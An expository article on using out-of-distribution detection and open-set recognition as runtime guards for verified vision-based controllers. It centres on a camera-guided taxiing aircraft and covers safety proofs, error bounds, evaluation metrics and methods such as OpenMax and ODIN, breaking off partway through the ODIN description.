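# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as guards on verified perception systems

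## Why a verified controller needs a guard on its perception

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies, while a machine-learning system runs, inputs that come from a different source than its training data. Open-set recognition is a related task in which a classifier sorts inputs among its known classes and rejects those that belong to none of them. Researchers developed both mainly on image classifiers, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term OOD detection to 2017. Engineers of aircraft, cars and drones use these methods as guards, which are runtime detectors that decide whether a controller may act on the perception system's current output. Guards are most clearly needed when the controller is verified, meaning that someone has proved that it keeps the vehicle within safe states under stated assumptions. One assumption is that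 perception errors stay within some bound, but a neural network that processes camera images has no guaranteed error bound for images unlike its training data.

### An aircraft on a runway

One example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer while taxiing down a runway. The camera faces forward and, in most versions of the example, is mounted on the right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between its direction and that line. A controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing built an experimental network called TaxiNet for this task, and several research groups have since worked on the same task, mostly in the flight simulator X-Plane.

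In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) study an aircraft that must stay less than 6 m from the centre line. They trained its network on 40,000 labelled images, all from clear mornings, then deployed it in weather that might turn to rain or snow during a run.

A proof about such a system starts from the dynamics. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which the offset p changes by vΔt sin θ in each time step Δt, and the heading θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ. Here v is the taxi speed (5 m/s), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), and φ is the steering angle, which the controller sets to −0.74p − 0.44θ. If the controller receives exact values of p and θ, the problem has only two dimensions. A program can divide the space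 of offsets and headings into small cells, work out which cells the aircraft could enter next from each one, and mark as safe every cell from which no chain of steps leads off the runway. The calculation is conservative, so an unmarked cell may still be safe.

A stronger proof allows for the disturbances and small estimation errors that real aircraft encounter. Sinha and colleagues assume that disturbances stay within a known set, and they fix a perception error bound, the largest difference between true and estimated state that the safety proof tolerates. Their bound is 1.3 m of cross-track error and 7 degrees of heading error. The theorem then covers every disturbance in the set and every error within the bound. To keep the aircraft within 6 m of the line, the controller has to hold the estimated offset below 4.7 m, because the true offset may be 1.3 m larger. A larger bound makes the controller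 more cautious, but perception errors will exceed a smaller bound more often in operation.

### Why nobody can prove the bound for all images

Proving the bound outright would require showing that, for every image the camera could take from a given position, the network's estimate lies within 1.3 m and 7 degrees of the truth. Modern verification tools can prove such a property for a defined set of images when the network is small, but the set of plausible camera images is hard to define. Even after shrinking each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels, Katz and colleagues point out that specifying the plausible inputs would mean defining all the images in pixel space that look like a runway. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) face the same obstacle in aircraft landing and name the lack of a mathematical model linking the aircraft's state to the camera image as a central challenge.

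Controllers that rely on camera images are usually verified by replacing the camera with a model of it. Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 simulator pictures to produce plausible runway images from the aircraft's state and two additional variables. They joined the generator to the control network, forming a single network with four inputs that existing tools can verify. The resulting guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, and the training pictures all came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. The group also measured how closely the generator could reproduce its training images. This is a sensible check, but it gives no information about weather absent from those images.

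Models that stand in for the camera have improved. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace inputs that had no physical meaning with physical quantities such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. In an emergency-braking benchmark that used an older grey-scale generator, their verification procedure settled all 10,000 starting cells, proving 6,536 safe and showing that each of the other 3,464 contains a trajectory that fails. But they train and test their image models on simulated frames, and they concede that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces, so that connection is still measured empirically.

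### When the weather changes after training

For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing gave Fremont, Chiu and colleagues TaxiNet without a description of its training images, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. They simulated over 4,000 random half-minute runs, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. When they replayed failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the steering controller met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from perception.

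Some causes were easy to guess, such as dim early-morning light and a crossing where another runway obscured the markings. A less obvious cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the picture on cloudless afternoons. The resulting erratic behaviour vanished when the group switched off shadows in the simulator. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%, and a version with extra images of the troublesome stretches reached 86%. Retraining is well worth doing, but it left one run in seven failing, and it covers only the conditions someone thought to simulate.

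Sinha and colleagues simulated 20 runs in which the sky was clear for the first 20 seconds and then it began to rain. The perception estimates were tolerable until then but degraded at once in the rain, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. A safety proof for the controller would still have been valid, but it would no longer have applied to the aircraft because its premise about perception was false.

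### The guard between network and controller

A guard sits between the network and the controller. At each time step it computes a novelty score, which is higher for less familiar inputs, from the image, the network's internal values or its output. While the score stays below a threshold, the controller uses the network's estimate. Above the threshold, the guard raises an alarm and the vehicle switches to a fallback, a backup behaviour that does not rely on the guarded perception. The taxiing aircraft brakes to a stop, for which it needs only its speed, measured by other sensors. Much of the literature calls the guard a runtime monitor or safety monitor. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that traditional monitors check a system's decisions and often assume that the estimate of its state is correct, but here that estimate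 may be wrong.

With a guard in the loop, the proof rests on a different premise. Sinha and colleagues prove that their aircraft stays safe if the perception error is within the bound at every step before the alarm, and they tested this argument in simulation. The network may now be wildly wrong on some images, provided that the guard flags the first of them in time. This requirement is weaker, since a guard can be over-cautious without causing an accident. But it must still hold for images that nobody can list in advance, so the original difficulty now applies to the guard.

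An ordinary runtime check compares a measured quantity with its limit, but *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that a perception system in operation has no ground truth to compare with. The guard has to infer errors indirectly, from disagreement with another sensor, a violation of physical law, inconsistency over time, or unusual behaviour in the network's decision mechanism. It also has to do so quickly, because at 5 m/s and ten images a second, the system moves another half metre for each frame of delay.

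The network's own confidence can be high on inputs unlike its training data, so it is an unreliable score for detecting them. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It assigned around 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability above 0.95.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Two kinds of change make an input unfamiliar. In a semantic shift, the input shows a class or object absent from training. In a covariate shift, the classes are the same but their appearance has changed, for example because of rain or a new camera. Formally, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes in a covariate shift, while p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label, does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. Its driving example of a semantic shift is a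 bicycle when no training class covers bicycles, and its example of a covariate shift is familiar traffic at night. Ferreira and colleagues instead use "semantic shift" for known objects that look unusual, such as an overturned truck, and call an unknown class a "novelty".

Rain, snow and darkness are all covariate shifts for the taxiing network, which returns two numbers and no class. A deer on the runway would be a semantic shift, which the network has no output to report. Yang and colleagues note that detection research concentrates on semantic shift, while researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model keeps working. A guard against bad weather therefore uses tools developed mainly to detect semantic shift.

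How far a novel input is from the training data matters, as well as what kind of novelty it is. Near-distribution novelty, or near-OOD, means new classes or conditions that closely resemble the training data, and far novelty means those that plainly do not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common benchmark, which contrasts ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with collections whose content is very different. Harder benchmarks divide ImageNet's own classes into known and unknown.

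Several neighbouring fields work on these problems under their own names. The distinctions below follow Yang and colleagues.

| Field | What it flags | Does it also classify the familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Departures from a predefined "normal", through either kind of shift | No |
| Novelty detection | Inputs from classes absent from training | No |
| Open-set recognition | Inputs from classes absent from training | Yes |
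| OOD detection | Canonically the same; in wider use, any input from a different source | Usually |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection differed mainly in their test sets. Open-set recognition usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD detection added a second dataset. Miyai and colleagues think this distinction has disappeared, at least in work built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In that work, "out-of-distribution" now describes an image that fits none of the class names the user supplies. This would be the wrong test for a guard, because a runway in heavy rain still fits the word "runway".

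### Three regions that need not coincide

"Unfamiliar" can also be relative to three different things. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is specified to operate. The training distribution is the source of the training data. The network's competence is the set of inputs it answers correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the three using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car developed for Europe.

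A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD because the car was not designed to handle it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a well-represented sign, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign. Conversely, a common speed-limit sign seen through a new make of camera may be out-of-distribution and still be classified correctly. Ferreira and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that all OOD data are dangerous or that all in-distribution data are safe.

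A novelty score has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. It is unlikely to flag the unlearned sign, because the training set contains many similar images. The term out-of-model-scope covers all inputs on which a particular network is wrong, whether or not they are novel. For the taxiing aircraft, that means every image on which the network's error exceeds 1.3 m or 7 degrees. Even the ODD can be vague, and Cheng and colleagues admit that for complex systems it is often given only implicitly, by the data set itself. A gap in the data is then indistinguishable from a limit of the design.

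### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In this invented example, a guard scores ten runway images, five from clear mornings and five from rain. The network's error exceeds the bound on all the rain images and none of the clear ones. The last two columns show the outcome at two thresholds, where the guard flags any image that scores above the threshold.

| Novelty score | Image | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 |
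|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Clear | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.10 | Clear | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.15 | Clear | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.20 | Clear | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.30 | Rain | False acceptance | Flagged |
| 0.40 | Rain | False acceptance | Flagged |
| 0.45 | Clear | Accepted | False alarm |
| 0.60 | Rain | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.80 | Rain | Flagged | Flagged |
| 0.90 | Rain | Flagged | Flagged |

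A false acceptance is an input that the guard should have flagged but passed to the controller. A false alarm is an acceptable input that it flagged. At 0.50, the guard accepts two of the five rain images and never stops the aircraft needlessly. At 0.25, it flags all five but stops the aircraft needlessly once.

Researchers usually compare scores with a figure that does not depend on one chosen threshold. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution input; chance gives 0.5. The ten images give 25 pairs of one rain and one clear image. The rain image scores higher in 23 of them (the clear image at 0.45 scores above the rain images at 0.30 and 0.40), so the AUROC is 0.92. The other common figure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five clear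 images, that means accepting all five, so the threshold must be at least 0.45. At 0.45, two of the five rain images also get through to the controller, so FPR95 is 40% despite the high AUROC.

The "FPR" in FPR95 stands for "false positive rate", but papers differ on what counts as a positive. Yang and colleagues, describing how researchers evaluate such detectors, count normal inputs as positives, so a false positive is an abnormal input that the detector accepts. Sinha and colleagues count alarms as positives, so a false positive is a false alarm. They also calculate the rate per run of the aircraft, whereas benchmark rates are usually per image. Hodge and colleagues ask that safety requirements for a detector be measurable, for instance a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Such a requirement must also state which inputs count as positive, because at the threshold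 of 0.50 the ten images above have a false positive rate of 40% by one convention and zero by the other.

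## Deciding what the guard must detect

Before engineers can tune or test a guard, they have to specify whether it should flag inputs unlike the training data, inputs on which the network is wrong, or inputs that break the assumption in the safety proof. In the table, x is an image, f(x) is the network's output, and s is the true state of the vehicle when the camera took the image.

| Target | Flag x when | Where |
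|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | x ∉ D | D is the set of inputs from the same source as the training data |
| Out-of-model-scope | f(x) ≠ Ω(x) | Ω(x) is the correct answer |
| Assumption violation | f(x) ∉ M(s) | M(s) is the set of answers that the proof tolerates in state s |

The OOD target depends only on the data, while the out-of-model-scope target changes with the network. The assumption target also depends on the controller and the vehicle, because they determine M(s). For the taxiing aircraft, M(s) contains every estimate within 1.3 m and 7 degrees of the truth.

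A network that estimates a distance is almost never exactly right, so the out-of-model-scope target needs a tolerance as well. If engineers use the proof's bound as the tolerance, this target is the same as the assumption target, but the tolerance often comes from another source. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) count an output of Boeing's TaxiNet as misbehaviour when it is off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees, a criterion from earlier work on the network alone. The four invented images below have heading errors near zero, and the targets disagree on three of them.

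| Image | Position error | Unlike the training data? | Wrong (over 1 m)? | Breaks the assumption (over 1.3 m)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 0.4 m | Yes | No | No |
| Clear morning | 1.2 m | No | Yes | No |
| Clear morning, shadow across the line | 2.0 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy rain | 5.0 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Much of the research on guards uses the OOD target. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this target is a poor proxy for detecting the network's errors. The proxy rests on the belief that a network does well on data like its training data and badly on everything else.

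It is unclear where D ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. The mildest change is easy to see, but the network still classifies four in five of those pictures correctly, so calling them OOD is a matter of judgement. Even with a sharp boundary, a perfect OOD detector would raise needless alarms on unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly and miss its errors on familiar ones.

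To measure how many errors get through, the group paired each of three in-distribution image collections with nine OOD sets. In each nine, three sets contained novel classes, three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelating, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. Testing two network designs on the 27 OOD sets gave 54 scenarios.

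The group knew the source of every image, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. They measured its recall, which is the share of the network's errors that it flags, and its precision, which is the share of flagged images that the network gets wrong. In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images. Precision was 1 for novel classes but considerably lower elsewhere, because the network still classified many of the altered images correctly.

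These recall figures depend on the mix of test images. If a network classifies 93.7% of 10,000 familiar images correctly and the test adds 10,000 images of novel classes, the network makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the novel ones, so a perfect OOD detector has a recall of 0.94. With only 1,000 novel images, its recall would be 0.61. A vehicle normally encounters far more familiar images than novel ones, so an even mix probably understates the share of errors that an OOD detector would miss.

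The target also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six published detectors, four that use the network's output and two that use its internal features. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image when its feature values fall outside the range found in training, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. For the other five detectors, they set the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test data. An operator could not know that threshold in advance, so those five detectors' results are somewhat optimistic.

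The same paper proposes a simple improvement, which is to fit the detector only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Developers usually fit it to the whole training set. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these looked like outliers in a two-dimensional plot of the features. Outliers stretch the boxes that Outside-the-Box draws around each class. Leaving the misclassified images out raised the detector's mean recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77 across the 54 scenarios, while mean precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small but consistent, and the group tested the change only on this detector, which needs no threshold.

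### What the OOD target still offers

Guérin and colleagues concede the main argument for detecting novel classes. A network with no class for deer cannot be right about a deer, and in general it gets every input from a novel class wrong. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the fallback should therefore not rely on getting a better estimate from the same network.

The taxiing network estimates offset and heading instead of assigning classes. A deer on the runway might leave both estimates accurate. In that case, the OOD target would require an alarm, but the out-of-model-scope and assumption targets would not, because the proof concerns only whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

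Another argument for OOD detection is that a novelty score needs no labelled failures to raise an alarm. Guérin and colleagues say that performance at catching errors is easy to compute because labelled data sets exist. This holds for benchmarks, but nobody can count a network's errors in conditions that nobody has recorded. A novelty score can raise an alarm in such conditions. Testing the score still requires choosing some unfamiliar images, and the result may not carry over to others. The argument therefore supports using novelty as a signal for the guard, but it does not show that detecting novelty is the right measure of success.

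The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping the existing detectors and including OOD images in the tests, but scoring each detector by the errors it catches. Ferreira and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add that a detector may catch errors well under one threat and badly under another, so it should be tested against every threat that the safety analysis identifies.

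A count of errors still treats them all as equally serious. An aircraft in the middle of the runway can tolerate an error that would be dangerous near the edge, and the safety proof contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

### Reading the assumption off a proof

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a simple car to illustrate how to derive a runtime check from a proof. The car is at position p on a line and must keep p above zero. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and makes a new choice at least every T seconds, so the car can travel at most to p + Tv before the next choice. If the controller only picks velocities for which p + Tv > 0, then p is still positive at the next choice. The same reasoning applies at every later choice, however long the trip. A program can therefore check p + Tv > 0 for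 every action.

That check assumes p is known. If a camera supplies an estimate q that is off by at most ε, the true position could be as low as q − ε, so the check becomes q − ε + Tv > 0. With q = 10 m, ε = 2 m and T = 1 s, the car may reverse at any speed below 8 m/s. But if the estimate is 3 m too high, the car is really at 7 m, and reversing at 7.5 m/s passes the check yet takes the car to −0.5 m. The proof therefore needs the assumption |q − p| ≤ ε, and a guard should flag the images for which that assumption fails.

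This assumption is the same everywhere on the line. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives one that varies with the state. The paper removes the camera and TaxiNet from the model of the taxiing aircraft and lets the estimates take any value. In its version, the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The coarsest model divides the offset into left, centre and right bands, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the line. It divides the heading in the same way, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right.

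The derivation starts from the failures and works backwards:

1. With perfect estimates the aircraft never fails, so the controller and the dynamics are sound by themselves.
2. Suppose that the aircraft is in the right band and heading right. Going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning right exceeds the angle limit, so only a left turn is safe.
3. The controller turns left on three of the nine reports: "centre, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "right, heading right". In this state, M(s) consists of those three reports.
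4. Repeating the calculation for every state gives the whole assumption.

Only one of the three reports in step 3 is correct, but all of them are safe. When the aircraft is in the centre band and heading straight, all nine reports are safe for one step, because no single command from there causes a failure. The resulting assumption is the weakest possible, meaning it rules out only networks that could cause a failure.

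A guard cannot apply this assumption directly because it has no access to the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a second version that refers only to the sequence of reports. This is possible because the aircraft starts in a known state in the model and each command has a fixed effect, so past reports determine the commands and hence the modelled position. If the network's first report is "left, heading straight", the controller turns right, and the guard stops the aircraft unless the next report is one of the three in step 3. This guard has only 7 internal states in the coarsest model, and 301 when the network has 303 possible reports.

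The proof covers every image, including images taken in fog or under attack, because it does not refer to images. It relies instead on the starting position and on a model in which each turn moves the aircraft exactly one band. Wind or a slippery surface could make the real position differ from the modelled one. The guard also stops the aircraft often on long runs. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images from Boeing, the group calculated that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

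### Which images other proofs cover

Other methods put information about the network's behaviour into the proof, which makes the result less pessimistic but limits the images it covers. The closed-loop study by Păsăreanu and colleagues replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 correctly, so the table gives a correct report for that heading a probability of 0.675. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. The study assumes that the images in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the 11,108 test images, so a guard must detect any shift in that distribution.

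The study includes a guard designed to detect errors instead of novelty. It checks whether values inside the network match patterns associated with errors above 1 m or 5 degrees. It passed 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on the three heading bands rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated probability of failure also fell. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. In the model, each new image has the same 17.9% chance of failing the check, so the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.6%. In persistent snow, however, successive images would probably fail together, so the very low abort rate the group reports may not hold.

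A single table can also hide large differences between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. The paper builds a separate model for each set and calculates the worst-case probability of excessive deviation over two periods of 20 time steps, with the aircraft almost always starting on the centre line.

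| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Both periods from the pooled images | 0.307 |

The method can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of conditions. If the chance of failure in every period is at most ε, and each period leaves the aircraft in a state from which that limit still holds, the chance of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, the chance over ten periods is at most 9.6%. The result covers only the conditions an expert lists, and only as far as each data set represents its condition. The guard must still detect other conditions, such as fog or a light level between those of the two data sets.

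*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a map M from each state s to a set of estimates M(s). The contract does not need a probability for every report, but it must meet two requirements over a stated range of states and environmental conditions. Conformance means that the network's estimate always lies in M(s). Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever estimate from M(s) the controller receives. If both hold, and the range includes every state the vehicle can reach, the real system is safe throughout those conditions.

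Engineers can prove that a system is correct if its perception estimates stay inside the contract, but they can only use sampling to estimate how often that happens. Li and colleagues estimate the share p of estimates that fall inside the contract from n random samples. If the observed share is r, then with probability at least 1 − δ, p is at least r − √(−ln δ / 2n). Showing with 99% confidence that p is at most one percentage point below r takes about 23,000 samples. But at ten images a second, even a share of 99% would mean an estimate outside the contract every ten seconds on average, and the proof allows for none. A guard is therefore needed inside the covered conditions as well as outside them.

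When the first contract fails, the group's algorithm narrows the range of conditions until it finds a contract that works or a counterexample. They applied it to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 m from the runway. The algorithm found lighting conditions under which the landing is safe, assuming the contract holds, and others, such as a low sun, that may lead to failure. A guard for a low sun need not be a novelty detector, because the sun's angle can be calculated from the time and the aircraft's position. Conditions that the engineers left out of the model still require one.

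Watson and colleagues point out that the method gives no estimate of the risk if the network breaks its contract. One response is to use the contract while the system runs. The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) infers from each observation a set of states the vehicle might be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. Vague perception then makes the controller cautious instead of triggering an alarm, but the method still checks conformance to the contract only on recorded data.

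### Proofs that include the images

Verification with an image model goes further and describes the images themselves, as Katz and colleagues do with their trained generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, caution that bounds from such learned generators may not contain everything the real system could do. The alternative is to derive the image from geometry, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry do for aircraft landing, but their method allows only one kind of change to the image, a rotation combined with a shift.

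Estornell and colleagues allow each object to move differently. For a robot arm with two links, they split the image into the background and the two links, and express each link's rotation and shift as a function of the joint angles. For a range of angles, they calculate lower and upper bounds for every pixel, reassemble the image, and pass the bounds through the controller and the dynamics. The result contains every state the arm could reach. A single tolerance for all pixels would work much less well, because a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for that would be useless.

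The group tested the method on three simple simulated tasks, in which the software that draws the images is known exactly. The proof covers every image that this software can produce from the chosen starting states. Real runway images also contain shadows, rain and worn paint, and the proof does not cover any of these that the software omits. A guard for this kind of proof should flag images that the software cannot produce. This is the OOD target with a precisely defined set in place of D. Such a guard can still raise needless alarms, because the controller may correctly handle an image that the software cannot produce.

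### A tight bound or a loose one

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that the contract for a perception component list the conditions it relies on, such as sensor quality and limits on distribution shift. When these conditions fail, the component should report "unknown". Someone still has to decide how much error the contract permits, which for the taxiing aircraft means choosing between more alarms and more caution.

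Loosening the bound from 1.3 m to 3 m would cut the largest estimated offset the controller can allow from 4.7 m to 3 m, and if the bound is loosened far enough, no controller can satisfy the proof. Li and colleagues similarly observe that a large enough M(s) in a contract will contain almost any network's estimates but may be useless for proving safety.

The tighter the error bound, the more images the guard must reject. On Boeing's test images, TaxiNet's average error was 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. If TaxiNet replaced the network that Sinha and colleagues trained, even a perfect guard would probably stop the aircraft on many ordinary images, because TaxiNet's average heading error exceeds their bound of 7 degrees.

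A bound that varies with the state can reduce both drawbacks, since it permits large errors near the centre line and only small ones near the edge. The calculation with nine possible reports shows how much room for error this can create. But the guard then needs the aircraft's approximate position, which comes mainly from the estimate the guard is supposed to check.

Whichever form the bound takes, the designer has to set it before comparing detectors, because it determines which accepted images count as false acceptances. Accepting the clear-morning image, which has a position error of 1.2 m, is correct under a bound of 1.3 m but a false acceptance under a bound of 1 m.

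## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

A guard compares a score with a threshold, and computing that score from the network's own output takes the least computation. Most such scores require a network that chooses among classes, such as a traffic-sign reader or the version of TaxiNet that reports heading bands, and do not apply directly to a network that returns only a distance and an angle.

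For each of its K classes, a classifier computes a number called a logit, written f_k(x) for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / Σ_j e^{f_j(x)}

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so a traffic sign classifier given a picture of a deer must divide all of the probability among traffic signs.

### Open space risk

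*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalised this problem for support vector machines, which separate classes with a plane. Everything on one side of the plane gets the same label, however far it is from any training example. In the paper's illustration, a classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels a raccoon a dog because the raccoon falls on the dog side.

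Their remedy begins with a measure of how much unexplored territory a classifier claims. Let f(x) be 1 where it recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, meaning the region far from the training data, and let S be a large ball that contains the positive training examples and the part of O that the classifier claims. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

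Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 10, the training dogs lie between 4 and 5, and anything more than half a unit from them counts as open space. A classifier that labels every value above 3.5 as "dog" covers a length of 6.5, of which 4.5 is open space, so its risk is 4.5/6.5, or about 0.69. A second boundary at 5.5 reduces the risk to zero. Scheirer and colleagues' classifier adds such a boundary.

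A classifier could also reduce the risk by accepting only a few points around the training examples, but it would then reject most real dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The designer still has to decide what "far" means and in which space to measure it. Pixel space is a poor choice for images because pixel values are sensitive to camera angle.

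### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measure distance in the space of logits, which they call activation vectors. Their reasoning is that related classes respond together. A real hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, while an image that merely resembles one in some respects tends to produce a different pattern. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step and adds an "unknown" output:

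1. For each class j, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Call the average μ_j.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to μ_j, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in their experiments). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, supplies this family of curves. The fitted curve W_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^{κ_j}) estimates the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for class j.
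3. For a new image, take the α classes with the highest logits (α = 10 worked best). Multiply the logit of the class ranked i-th by the weight ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α)·W(d), so that a distant image loses much of its top logit.
4. Add up the amounts removed, and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

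The steps above use the cumulative curve W, as the paper's text specifies, although step 3 of its pseudocode gives only the exponential.

Suppose a classifier's logits for three classes are (6, 2, 1). Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98. If the image lies far from that class's average and the weight on the first logit falls to 0.4, the logits become (2.4, 2, 1), and the 3.6 removed from the first becomes the logit of the unknown class. The unknown class then has the highest probability, 0.63. For an image close to the average, the weights stay at 1 and the first class has a probability of 0.97.

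Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only as measured among activation vectors. Two very different images can produce nearly the same vector, and the proof does not cover this case. They also concede that the method will probably accept an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another species of shark, so step 5 also keeps an ordinary threshold.

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tests OpenMax on AlexNet, trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 80,000 test images were 50,000 from those classes, 15,000 from 360 classes no longer in the training set, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks classify with near certainty. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network and 3,450 more than softmax with its best threshold. It did particularly well on the fooling images, which a camera on a vehicle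 is unlikely to meet by chance. Choosing its settings also requires some unknown images.

Boult et al. later reviewed this line of work in *Learning and the Unknown*. They judged the existing techniques insufficient for deep networks and warned that unknown inputs need not appear uncertain to the system. The softmax score relies on unknown inputs appearing uncertain.

### The softmax baseline and ODIN

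Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It is the highest softmax probability, and the novelty score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that correctly classified images tend to have higher top probabilities than either misclassified images or images from elsewhere, so the score was meant to detect both out-of-model-scope and OOD inputs. They cautioned that the probability is misleading on its own, because networks assign high values to many wrong answers. It can still rank images usefully, and a guard with a threshold needs only the ranking.

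In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tried to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images without retraining the network. Their detector, ODIN, makes two changes:

- It divides all logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, so that p_k(x; T) = e^{f_k(x)/T} / Σ_j e^{f_j(x)/T}.
- It alters the image slightly in the direction that raises the winning probability, giving x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ log p_max(x; T)). The novelty score is 1 − p_max(x′; T).

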